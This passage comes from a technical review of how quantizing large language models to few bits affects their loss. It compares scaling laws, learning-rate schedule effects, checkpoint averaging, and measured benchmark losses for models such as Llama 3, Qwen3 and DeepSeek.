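| 405 billion | 48 trillion | 196 trillion | 0.3 |

If quantization increased the loss by 1.5, the correct next token would typically keep 22 percent of its original probability. At 3 bits, the increase would reach 0.2 after 0.3 trillion training tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and after 2.6 trillion for the 405-billion-parameter model. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that low-bit quantization might not be desirable for future models.

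The projection goes far beyond the evidence, since 100 trillion tokens is nearly 500 times the training data of the last Pythia checkpoint used. It also depends on the choice of fit. The 4-bit thresholds match the fit to 4-bit results alone. The joint formula for all bit widths would put the 0.2 threshold at about 10 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model and 22 trillion for the largest one, roughly half as many as the 4-bit fit gives. The two fits differ less at 7 billion parameters, where the joint formula gives 3.8 trillion.

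Training data had also not grown as expected by mid-2025. The largest figure in Epoch AI's table, which runs to July 2025, is 29 trillion tokens, for Mistral Large 2. The other models with a listed figure from mid-2024 onwards trained on between 6.5 and 18 trillion.

But part of the projection can already be tested on existing models. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the thresholds for a model of about its size imply a 4-bit quantization loss of more than 0.4. By the test above, that is around ten times the level at which further training would start to make the quantized model worse.

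### Models trained in few bits

A critical data size could also exist for models trained with few bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports 366 training runs, mostly of models with 41 to 679 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens. The fitted law adds to the usual loss formula a penalty that grows with D^0.516 / N^0.237, where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the law predicts a critical data size of 1,730 trillion tokens for 16-bit training, 27 trillion for FP8 and 0.4 trillion for 4-bit floating point. If parameters and tokens both grow tenfold, the penalty grows by a factor of 1.9, close to the figure from Ouyang and colleagues' law.

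The 4-bit estimate is only four times as long as the longest of those runs, but the FP8 estimate is about 270 times as long. Whether a limit exists also depends on the form of the law. In Kumar and colleagues' law for low-precision training, using fewer bits has the same effect as removing some of the parameters, however many tokens the model sees, so more data always helps. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) likewise makes the loss from a quantized model's limited capacity depend only on its size and number format. Because that part of the loss doesn't grow with data, it cannot create a critical data size.

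### How many bits would be enough?

If the laws are right, the obvious remedy for an overtrained model is to quantize it to a higher precision. Kumar and colleagues studied this choice with a simple cost model in which training is free and the cost of inference is proportional to N·P, the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. They searched numerically for the model size, number of training tokens and precision that gave the lowest loss at each inference cost.

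If only serving compute is limited, the best number of training tokens is the critical data size, the point beyond which more data does harm. The best parameter count N and token count D grew as powers of the serving budget, while the best precision grew only with its logarithm, because each added bit divides the quantization loss by a constant factor. Each tenfold increase in size also divides the other parts of the loss by a constant factor, so adding a fixed number of bits each time is enough to keep up.

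The fitted constants imply that the best precision rises by roughly 0.9 bits for every tenfold increase in parameters. Keeping quantization loss constant would take only one bit per 4.5 orders of magnitude, as calculated above. The best precision rises faster because a better model has less other loss left to remove, which makes reducing quantization loss more worthwhile. Even so, a model that is best at 4 bits would need to become more than 10,000 times larger before 8 bits was the better choice. Kumar and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and warn that the predicted amounts of data are unrealistically large because the analysis ignores training costs.

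Real developers have already chosen to overtrain, and for them a few extra bits would recover most of the lost quality. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 14 trillion training tokens in the example above, the predictions are:

| Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Loss, Kumar and colleagues | Loss, Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 GB | 2.16 | 2.37 |
| 5 | 4.4 GB | 2.00 | 2.08 |
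| 6 | 5.3 GB | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 7 GB | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| 16 | 14 GB | 1.96 | 1.96 |

At 8 bits, the small model would be about as good as the 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model, which needs 35 GB. Overtraining would still save a lot of memory, but less than it would if quantizing to 4 bits caused no loss.

Using more bits increases a model's memory use more than it slows the model down. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) reports measurements for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Going from 4 to 8 bits raised the model's memory use from 4.0 to 7.8 GB and increased the time to generate a token by 54 percent, from 3.8 to 5.8 milliseconds. At 16 bits, the model used 15.5 GB and took 9.9 milliseconds per token.

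Widths of 5 and 6 bits are also practical when only the weights are in low precision, because software can unpack the weights before the multiplication.

A developer with a fixed amount of memory could instead use a smaller model with more bits per parameter. Qwen3-4B at 8 bits takes 4.3 GB, nearly the same as Qwen3-8B at 4 bits, and generates a token in 2.5 milliseconds instead of 3.8. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, halving a model from 8 to 4 billion parameters adds about 0.05 to its loss, so the larger model at 4 bits is better only if quantization adds less than that. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that 4 bits is nearly always best for a fixed amount of memory, but they tested models trained on very few tokens per parameter, which should have small quantization losses under either law. For heavily overtrained models, both laws predict that the best choice would shift towards more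 bits and fewer parameters.

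## Is the amount of data the cause, or the learning rate schedule?

Much of the rise in quantization loss that the late-2024 studies attributed to the amount of training data seems to come from the learning rate schedule, which controls how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues concluded this from following large open training runs and training small models under different schedules. The amount of data still has some effect, at least in very small models trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter.

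### Why data and schedule are hard to separate

The learning rate scales every correction that the optimizer makes to the weights. Developers raise it to a peak during a short warm-up and lower it later, because smaller steps let the model settle at a lower loss. Two schedules are common:

- **Cosine.** The rate starts to fall right after the warm-up and follows half a cosine wave down to a low value at the end of the run.
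- **Warmup-stable-decay (WSD).** The rate stays constant for most of the run and then falls quickly in a final phase, the cooldown.

A cosine schedule requires the developer to fix the length of the run in advance. With WSD, the developer can start a cooldown from any point of one long run, so comparing different amounts of training takes much less compute.

Kumar and colleagues used separate, finished runs, which avoids the main weakness of Ouyang and colleagues' mid-run checkpoints, where the learning rate fell as the number of tokens rose. But a longer cosine run also spends more steps at low learning rates. If the schedule ends at zero, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of the run, which is 0.3 billion tokens in a run of 1.5 billion and 5 billion in a run of 26 billion. The models trained on 17 times as much data therefore also had 17 times as much training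 at a low rate, and either could have raised their quantization loss.

### What happened in large training runs

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion training tokens. (A workshop version of the study, *Training Dynamics Impact Quantization Degradation*, went up to 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens.) They used GPTQ at 3 and 4 bits and measured the increase in loss from quantization as a percentage of the unquantized model's loss, so a rise from 2.00 to 2.04 is 2 percent. The same absolute increase becomes a slightly larger percentage as the model's loss falls, but this effect is far too small to explain the jumps they found.

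The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained on 11 trillion tokens with a WSD schedule. Its 4-bit quantization loss rose quickly at the start, then stayed nearly flat for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. By Kumar and colleagues' law, the loss should have more than tripled between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens, before the cooldown began. When the learning rate then fell, the quantization loss jumped far above any earlier value.

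The OLMo 2 models, which have 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, were trained with a cosine learning rate schedule for the first 4 to 6 trillion tokens and then a short, steep linear decay. The 3-bit quantization loss grew gradually in the first phase and sharply in the second. But the second phase also switched to higher-quality text, so these runs alone cannot show that the falling learning rate caused the jump. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues accept that the learning rate may not be the direct cause.

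Two of the other projects gave messier results. Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, had large and erratic quantization losses from the beginning, which may indicate a numerical problem. It is also the only model in the study trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the reliable evidence ends at about 11 trillion. In Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, the ordinary loss spiked briefly and recovered, but the 4-bit quantization loss rose sharply at that point, and the group could not explain why. Quantization loss still increased in both models as the learning rate fell.

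SmolLM3's quantization loss also rose and fell during its later training stages. Training on longer texts reduced it, and a stage meant to teach reasoning raised it a lot. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered it again, as did preference optimization, which trains a model to favor better answers over worse ones. A law based on the total number of tokens would predict a small rise at every stage.

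### Small models with controlled schedules

To separate the effect of the schedule from that of the amount of data, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on a single collection of web text. They kept the learning rate constant for most of a 100-billion-token run and started extra cooldowns at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens. Quantization loss rose during every cooldown and ended at about the same level each time, whereas Kumar and colleagues' law predicts that it would roughly triple between 10 and 100 billion tokens. The pattern was the same with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes.

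The group then repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with 70-million and 160-million-parameter models. Under a cosine schedule, quantization loss rose with the number of tokens, as in the original. Under WSD, it rose more slowly in the smaller model and didn't rise at all in the larger one. The WSD models could also reach a lower loss before quantization, so having learned less doesn't explain why they were easier to quantize.

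A cosine schedule isn't always worse, however. One cosine run with a much higher peak rate ended with both a lower ordinary loss and a lower quantization loss than the WSD runs in the same comparison. The length of a cosine run also affected quantization loss, but the peak rate mattered more. Quantization loss therefore depends on the whole course of the learning rate, not just its final value.

The researchers also tested whether growing gradients were the cause. The optimizer uses gradients to update the model's weights, and they often grow near the end of training. Switching to AdamC, an optimizer designed to limit this growth, made the gradients grow less, but the quantization loss was almost identical.

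### Why a falling learning rate could make rounding costlier

The proposed explanation is that a lower learning rate lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply, so that rounding errors do more damage. A simplified case with a single weight shows how this can happen. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is roughly

L = ½ · λx²

where x is the weight's distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. Each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η replaces x with (1 - ηλ)x. If λ is less than 2/η, x shrinks and the weight settles. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the one before, and the weight leaves the valley.

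With a learning rate of 0.01, training can settle only where the curvature is below 200. Lowering the rate to 0.001 raises that limit to 2,000. If rounding moves the weight by 0.01, it adds ½λ(0.01)² to the loss, where λ is the curvature. The same rounding error therefore adds 0.01 to the loss at a curvature of 200 and 0.1 at a curvature of 2,000.

Researchers call this limit the edge of stability because training often stays near it. Language models have millions of weights, noisy gradients and optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight, so the exact limit of 2/η does not apply to them. The simplified case suggests only the likely direction of the effect.

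Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found changes in curvature that fit this explanation. While the learning rate was constant, only the curvature in the steepest direction rose, and only early on. During a cooldown, it rose in all of the 25 steepest directions. In models trained at lower learning rates, rounding changed the weights less but raised the loss more, as both 2024 groups had suspected. This is a correlation, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present the link to curvature as a hypothesis.

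A more direct test is to train a model specifically to reach flatter regions. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does this. At every step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favors weights whose neighbors also have a low loss.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) compared SAM with the standard optimizer, AdamW. For a 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, SAM lowered the 4-bit quantization loss from 0.14 to 0.08. With the largest amounts of data, the loss with SAM was between a third and a half of the loss with AdamW.

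They also took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more. With SAM in this last stage, the model lost 40 percent less of its benchmark performance at 4 bits than with the original recipe. Its average score before quantization was slightly lower, at 42.9 instead of 43.2. SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step, but using it only during the decay adds about a tenth to the compute for the whole run.

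The benefit can be smaller. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), rounding a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to 4 bits raised its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) by 11.1 percent after training with AdamW and by about 10.4 percent after training with SAM. This supports the explanation based on curvature, but training for flatness removed only a small part of the damage.

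### What developers can change

If the training recipe causes much of the quantization loss, developers can reduce that loss without training on less data. The simplest change is to use a higher peak learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a small model at peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 and found that the loss before quantization was similar, but the higher rate gave a lower loss after quantization. They saw the same pattern when they trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 300 billion tokens at four rates, although its quantization losses were smaller.

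Raising the learning rate eventually makes the unquantized model worse, but Watts and colleagues found that it kept reducing the damage from 4-bit quantization, even at ten times the rate that was best for the unquantized model's loss. They also found that a cooldown lasting 20 percent of the run gave the lowest loss before quantization, but one lasting 10 percent gave a better model at 4 bits.

Stronger weight decay also helps. Among models that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained to a similar loss, those with more weight decay degraded less when quantized, though the effect was smaller than that of the learning rate.

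Averaging several checkpoints is an alternative to lowering the learning rate. At a constant rate, the weights fluctuate around a gradually improving path, and averaging cancels part of this noise. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints of their 160-million-parameter model, saved 500 steps apart. At full precision, the averaged model was better than an ordinary checkpoint from the constant phase but worse than a model after a cooldown. At 3 bits, it had a lower loss than every model with a cooldown.

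Averaging also helped in the open models. For OLMo-1B, an average of released checkpoints had a lower loss than the individual checkpoints, both before and after 4-bit quantization. For the larger OLMo 2 models, the developers had averaged the models from several final training runs, and quantization degraded these averages less than any of the models that went into them.

Averaging has a cost, because it mixes in older checkpoints that have learned less. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, describe this as a trade-off between lag and noise. If w_d is the share given to the checkpoint that is d saves old, the lag is the average age, Σ d·w_d. The share of the noise variance that remains is Σ w_d², provided that the noise in different checkpoints is independent. For ten checkpoints, the common choices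 compare as follows:

| Method | Average age, in saves | Noise variance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint only | 0 | 100% |
| More weight on recent checkpoints (linear) | 3 | 13% |
| Equal weights | 4.5 | 10% |

The best way to average checkpoints depends on the number of bits. In tests on a 125-million-parameter model, weighting checkpoints equally worked better at 2 bits, while giving more weight to recent ones worked better at 4. This fits the theory that Wang and colleagues derived from a simplified version of GPTQ, in which removing noise is more worthwhile when rounding is coarser.

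For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, their averaging method had a lower mean perplexity across 2, 3 and 4 bits than two schedules with learning rate decay. Most of the advantage came at 2 bits, so the result is weaker evidence for replacing the cooldown in a model meant for 4 bits. A developer who plans to serve a model at 16 bits still has good reason to decay the learning rate, since decay gave the best full-precision loss in Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' comparison.

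### What remains of the data effect

Kumar and colleagues tried a linear decay on their smallest model and the effect remained, so the exact shape of the cosine curve wasn't responsible. But a linear decay also runs from the end of the warm-up to the end of training, so longer runs still had proportionally longer decays. Training at a constant rate followed by a cooldown, as in the later replication, could separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the schedule.

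The data effect did not disappear completely in that replication. Quantization loss still grew with data in the 70-million-parameter model, and it rose slightly even in the 160-million-parameter model while the learning rate was constant.

Watts and colleagues found stronger evidence that the amount of data matters. They trained 60-million-parameter models on 12 to 192 billion tokens, or 200 to 3,200 per parameter, with a constant learning rate and a cooldown over the last tenth of each run. Among the models trained with AdamW throughout, those trained on the most tokens were the most sensitive to 4-bit quantization. Longer runs also had longer cooldowns, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of tokens. But it does show that switching to WSD alone does not eliminate the problem in a small, heavily overtrained model.

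Differences in peak learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Kumar and colleagues used a peak of 0.0006 for their smallest model, and a rate of 0.0003 gave the best ordinary loss in Watts and colleagues' 60-million-parameter models. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used 0.003 in their experiment with several cooldowns. These values are not strictly comparable between training setups, but the groups that found a strong data effect used much lower rates. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' models also had more parameters and fewer tokens per parameter, at most about 625.

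Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise raised perplexity more in models trained on more tokens, and after enough tokens, further training made the noisy model worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

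These models all finished at the same learning rate, so the final rate cannot explain the result. However, the runs used cosine schedules, so the longer ones again spent more steps at low rates. Random noise also differs from rounding error, because methods such as GPTQ round weights so that the errors partly cancel.

Springer and colleagues also analyzed a much simpler network, with two linear layers, in which more training increases sensitivity without any learning rate schedule. The network learns a set of features one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Learning a feature of size σ lowers the squared error by σ². But once the network has learned it, noise with variance γ² in each weight distorts it and adds 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the width of the network. The change in error from learning one more feature is therefore

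(2dγ² - σ) · σ

Learning the feature helps if σ is greater than 2dγ² and hurts if σ is smaller. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.1. Learning a feature of size 1 removes an error of 1 and adds an error of 0.1. Learning a feature of size 0.05 removes only 0.0025 and adds 0.005, so the noisy network would do better without it. Training in this model uses infinitely small steps, so the extra sensitivity comes entirely from what the network has learned. The same mechanism could plausibly explain a data effect in language models, but they are far more complicated.

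In larger models, the evidence is mixed. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions and found that the one trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. They saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion. Each model's checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so, as in Ouyang and colleagues' study, the effect of more data can't be separated from that of a lower learning rate.

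Longer training can therefore still make a model harder to quantize, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the training recipe. The exponents of D in the 2024 laws describe the combined effect of more data and the learning rate schedules that came with it. The critical data sizes calculated from them could be much too low for a model trained with a higher learning rate or a short cooldown. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 160-million-parameter WSD runs showed no sign of a critical data size.

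None of these studies measured the separate effect of data in a large model. SmolLM3's quantization loss stayed nearly constant for 10 trillion tokens, but its developers ran only one main cooldown, at the end. If that cooldown had started after 1 trillion tokens, the jump in quantization loss might have been just as large, or much smaller. To find out, researchers would need to start cooldowns of the same length at several points in a run of that size and quantize the model after each one.

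## How much do large models lose today when quantized after training?

Large models typically lose 1 or 2 percent of their average benchmark score when quantized to 4 bits with a good method, and almost nothing at 8 bits. Small models lose more, and accuracy drops more on hard reasoning problems than on easy questions.

These small losses are consistent with the finding that a model can get harder to quantize as it trains. Better rounding methods and larger models can reduce quantization losses across the field even if each model's quantization loss grows during training.

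### How 4-bit rounding improved

In 2022, GPTQ rounded a 175-billion-parameter model to 4 bits with little damage, but smaller models were harder to quantize. For models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, *LLM-QAT* (2023) recommended quantizing after training at 8 bits, but training with rounded weights at 4 bits. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for Large Language Models* (2024) reported that 4-bit models scored about as well as the originals on benchmarks. At 2 bits, GPTQ pushed perplexity above 38,000, and the models struggled to write coherent text.

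Smaller blocks account for some of the progress. In *An Empirical Study of LLaMA3 Quantization*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured Llama 3's perplexity after quantizing it with many methods. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, the quantization loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the quantized model's perplexity to the original's. With GPTQ at 3 bits and no blocks, Llama 3 8B had a quantization loss of 1.6 on C4, a collection of web text. With blocks of 128 weights, each with its own scale, the loss was 0.4.

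Rotations deal with outliers in another way. The software multiplies the activations x by a matrix R that preserves lengths, and builds the opposite rotation into the weights W:

(W·Rᵀ)·(R·x) = W·x

The product stays the same, but R spreads each outlier over many values. For example, a rotation can turn the activations (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). This halves the largest value and therefore the rounding step.

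The choice of method matters most when both weights and activations are quantized to 4 bits. In that setting, SmoothQuant, an older method that shifts outliers from the activations into the weights, raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.1 to 4,300. SpinQuant, which learns a rotation for each model, raised it only to 7.1.

Researchers have also improved the choice of scales. The best scale for a block depends on how GPTQ will adjust the remaining weights as it rounds. In *Replay the Curvature*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) try up to ten scales for each block, simulate the adjustments each would cause, and keep the scale that leaves the smallest error.

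They tested this on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. With weights and activations in NVFP4, the model kept 99.4 percent of its original score over seven benchmarks, compared with 96.7 percent for ordinary GPTQ. A method based on rotations came last of nine, at 93.9 percent. NVFP4's blocks of 16 values already limit the effect of an outlier to its 15 neighbors, so rotation probably helps less there.

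Smaller blocks take extra storage, but methods also differ in how much loss they cause at the same number of bits. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) compares GPTQ with a newer method, HPTQ, on Llama 3.2 3B. At an average of 3.125 bits per weight, GPTQ's quantization loss on C4 was 0.34 and HPTQ's was 0.16.

### Testing the 2024 laws on Llama 3

Ouyang and colleagues' thresholds for a 7-billion-parameter model imply a 4-bit quantization loss of about 0.44 at 15 trillion training tokens, the number used to train Llama 3 8B. The table compares this prediction and similar ones for 3 bits and for the 70-billion-parameter model with losses calculated from the perplexities that Huang and colleagues measured. All the measurements used blocks of 128 weights and left the activations at 16 bits.

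| Llama 3 model | Predicted loss | Plain rounding, C4 | GPTQ, C4 | GPTQ, Wikipedia | AWQ, C4 | AWQ, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 4 bits | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 8B, 3 bits | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 70B, 4 bits | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 70B, 3 bits | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The law greatly overestimated the losses of the 8-billion-parameter model. With GPTQ, the measured loss was about a quarter of the prediction or less at 4 bits, and about a seventh or less at 3 bits. Blocks explain only part of the gap, because GPTQ's 4-bit loss without them was 0.25 on C4 and 0.14 on Wikipedia text, still well below the predicted 0.44. The predictions are close to the results for plain rounding, but probably by coincidence, because Ouyang and colleagues fitted the law to GPTQ results.

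These measurements also place Llama 3 8B near its critical data size rather than far past it. The law predicted a 4-bit loss roughly ten times the level at which more training starts to do harm, but the loss measured with GPTQ and AWQ was between half and three times that level.

When quantized to 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model lost almost nothing on C4 but 0.13 on Wikipedia text, not far below the prediction. On the Wikipedia text, it lost more than the smaller model at both 3 and 4 bits, although both laws predict the opposite for models trained on the same number of tokens.

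Differences of a few hundredths in the table mean little. Huang and colleagues reported perplexities to one decimal place, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.03 in the larger model's Wikipedia losses. On C4, the 8-bit AWQ version of the smaller model scored better than the original, which suggests that the tools did not all measure C4 the same way.

A comparison between Llama 2 and Llama 3 better fits the direction the laws predict. *MARR* (2026) reports results for the 70-billion-parameter version of each, with weights and activations in 4 bits. Quantization with a variant of GPTQ raised Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 3.32 to 3.69 and Llama 3's from 2.85 to 6.63. Loss rose by 0.11 for Llama 2 and 0.84 for Llama 3.

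Llama 3 trained on 7.5 times as many tokens as Llama 2, which should multiply the loss from quantization by 3.7 under Ouyang and colleagues' 4-bit fit. The loss actually grew by a factor of 8. But neither law covers rounded activations, and the two models also differ in their training text and recipe.

### Reasoning, long inputs and other languages

Researchers at NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run the NVFP4 format, report small losses from converting DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from FP8 to NVFP4. In *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model's score fell from 85 to 84 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 81 to 80 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 89 to 91, a difference of less than one of the exam's 30 problems. Because the comparison starts from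 FP8, it leaves out any loss between 16 and 8 bits.

Outside researchers have found similar averages for other large models. Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, used ordinary NVFP4 as a baseline for a more aggressive compression method of their own, so they had little reason to flatter it. These are its average scores on six benchmarks:

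| Model | Original | NVFP4 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion parameters | 82.4 | 81.9 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 80.3 | 79.0 | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.3 | 72.4 | 98.8% |

The Kimi result is weaker evidence than the other two because Moonshot already releases that model in INT4. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) also found little damage in a smaller test. Rounding the experts of a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B to another 4-bit format changed its scores on three benchmarks by about one point each, and one score rose.

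Small models lose more than large ones when quantized after training. *LATMiX* (2026) reports that in NVFP4, with the same rounding method, Llama 3.2 1B kept 92.5 percent of its average score, Qwen3-1.7B kept 94.4 percent and Qwen3-8B kept 98.1 percent.

The losses can be serious when a small model has to reason at length. In *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), quantizing Qwen3-4B-Thinking to NVFP4 cut its score on the 2025 AIME exam from 79.6 to 62.9 percent. Its GPQA score fell by 4.4 points and its score on a programming benchmark by 6.8. The quantized model still solved 98 percent of the easy programming problems, and most of the loss was on medium and hard ones.

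Small errors that accumulate over many steps could explain such large drops. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, and the model gets each one right 99.8 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It would finish correctly 82 percent of the time. If quantization lowered its accuracy per step to 99.6 percent, it would finish correctly 67 percent of the time.

Real models correct their own mistakes, and quantization can disrupt that too. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52 percent of failures, the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

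*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends either 8-bit weights and activations or 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations as essentially lossless for reasoning. It found larger losses on harder tasks and in models trained by reinforcement learning.

Quantizing to 4 bits also tends to reduce accuracy more on long inputs and in languages other than English. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. At 8 bits, the models kept most of their accuracy at every input length. At 4 bits, they tended to do worse on longer inputs, and they lost significantly more accuracy when the input was not in English. The losses varied widely between models and tasks.

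An average can hide such losses, especially when one test makes up most of it. Ding and colleagues weighted their average by the number of questions, and about 12,000 of the 15,461 questions came from MMLU-Pro and only 198 from GPQA. With GPTQ, the 397-billion-parameter model's GPQA score fell from 55 to 46 percent, which lowered the overall average by only about 0.1 points.

A median has a similar drawback. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a median recovery of 99.5 percent over 35 benchmarks, after brief training to repair the damage from NVFP4. The median would be the same whether the worst few benchmarks had fallen by 2 percent or 20.

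But a large change on one benchmark does not always mean that quantization damaged the model. Lee and colleagues found that NVFP4 lowered Qwen3.5-397B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 85.1 to 78.9. When Ding and colleagues tested the same model, the original scored 92.2 and the nine NVFP4 versions scored between 89.5 and 93.0. The six-point drop may therefore depend on how Lee and colleagues ran the benchmark or chose the scales. Scores on small tests also vary by chance. GPTQ seemed to raise the GPQA score of Llama 3.3 70B by 4.5 points, although rounding is unlikely to have improved its knowledge of science.

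### Do all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model count?

Like Kimi K2, other large mixture-of-experts models look much less overtrained if we count all their parameters instead of only the active ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025) give both the sizes and the training tokens of such models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives them for a very small dense model, here counted without its embedding parameters:

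| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.88 billion | All | 5.03 trillion | 5,700 | 5,700 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | All | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | All | 15 trillion | 210 | 210 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 110 |
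| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 16 |

Moonshot's newer *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Even if it had trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that would have been only 12 tokens per total parameter.

Ouyang and colleagues' 4-bit fit gives Kimi K2 a quantization loss of about 0.07 if all parameters are counted and 0.25 if only the active ones are.

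There is a good argument for counting all of Kimi K3's weights. In each layer, the model sends a token to 16 of 896 experts, so the average expert processes only one token in 56. Its weights are therefore trained on far less text than those of a dense model given the same data. If longer training makes a model harder to quantize by packing more information into each weight, the experts should be easier to quantize than a dense model's weights.

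The attention layers and any shared experts still process every token, but they hold a small share of the weights, so developers can keep them in higher precision with little extra memory. Lee and colleagues compressed only the experts, and the check in *Asynchronous Reasoning* also left everything else at 16 bits. This helps mixture-of-experts models in practice, but their good scores are partly a result of not rounding the most heavily trained weights.

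Experts are difficult to round with GPTQ because it relies on sample text, and an expert that processes one token in 56 receives little of it.

Measurements from one family of models point both ways. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) reports perplexities for Qwen3 models in a 4-bit integer format similar to NVFP4, without any sample text to guide the rounding. They correspond to these quantization losses:

| Qwen3 model | Type | Quantization loss |
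|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Dense | 0.32 |
| 4B | Dense | 0.13 |
| 8B | Dense | 0.13 |
| 32B | Dense | 0.13 |
| 30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 0.05 |
| 235B-A22B | Mixture of experts | 0.18 |

The model with 30 billion total parameters lost less than half as much as the dense model of about the same size. It also lost less than the dense model with 4 billion parameters, which is close to the first model's active size. This supports counting all the parameters, or at least more than the active ones. But the largest model lost more than every dense model with at least 4 billion parameters, although it lost less than 0.001 in an 8-bit integer format. Having many total parameters may make a model easier to quantize, but it doesn't guarantee a small loss at 4 bits.

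### Does a small quantization loss mean that a model is undertrained?

Ouyang and colleagues propose that a quantization loss near zero is a sign of undertraining, and they suggest that the largest models may still be far from sufficiently trained. If they are right, today's small losses could mean that developers are leaving capacity unused.

This inference works only if nothing else changes the quantization loss much, but the rounding method changes it a great deal. Applying their 4-bit thresholds to Llama 3 8B's losses on C4 gives three different estimates of its training tokens from the same weights: 12 trillion with plain rounding, 2 trillion with GPTQ and 0.15 trillion with AWQ. The model was actually trained on 15 trillion tokens.

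The training recipe also affects how much a model loses when quantized. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' runs with cooldowns at different points, the final quantization losses did not indicate which model had trained the longest.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* that quantizing to 3 bits with AWQ, in blocks of 128, raised perplexity on C4 from 10.4 to 23.8 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 9.2 to 11.6 for Llama 3 8B. They attribute the difference to Qwen3's more thorough pretraining, which would leave it with less redundancy.

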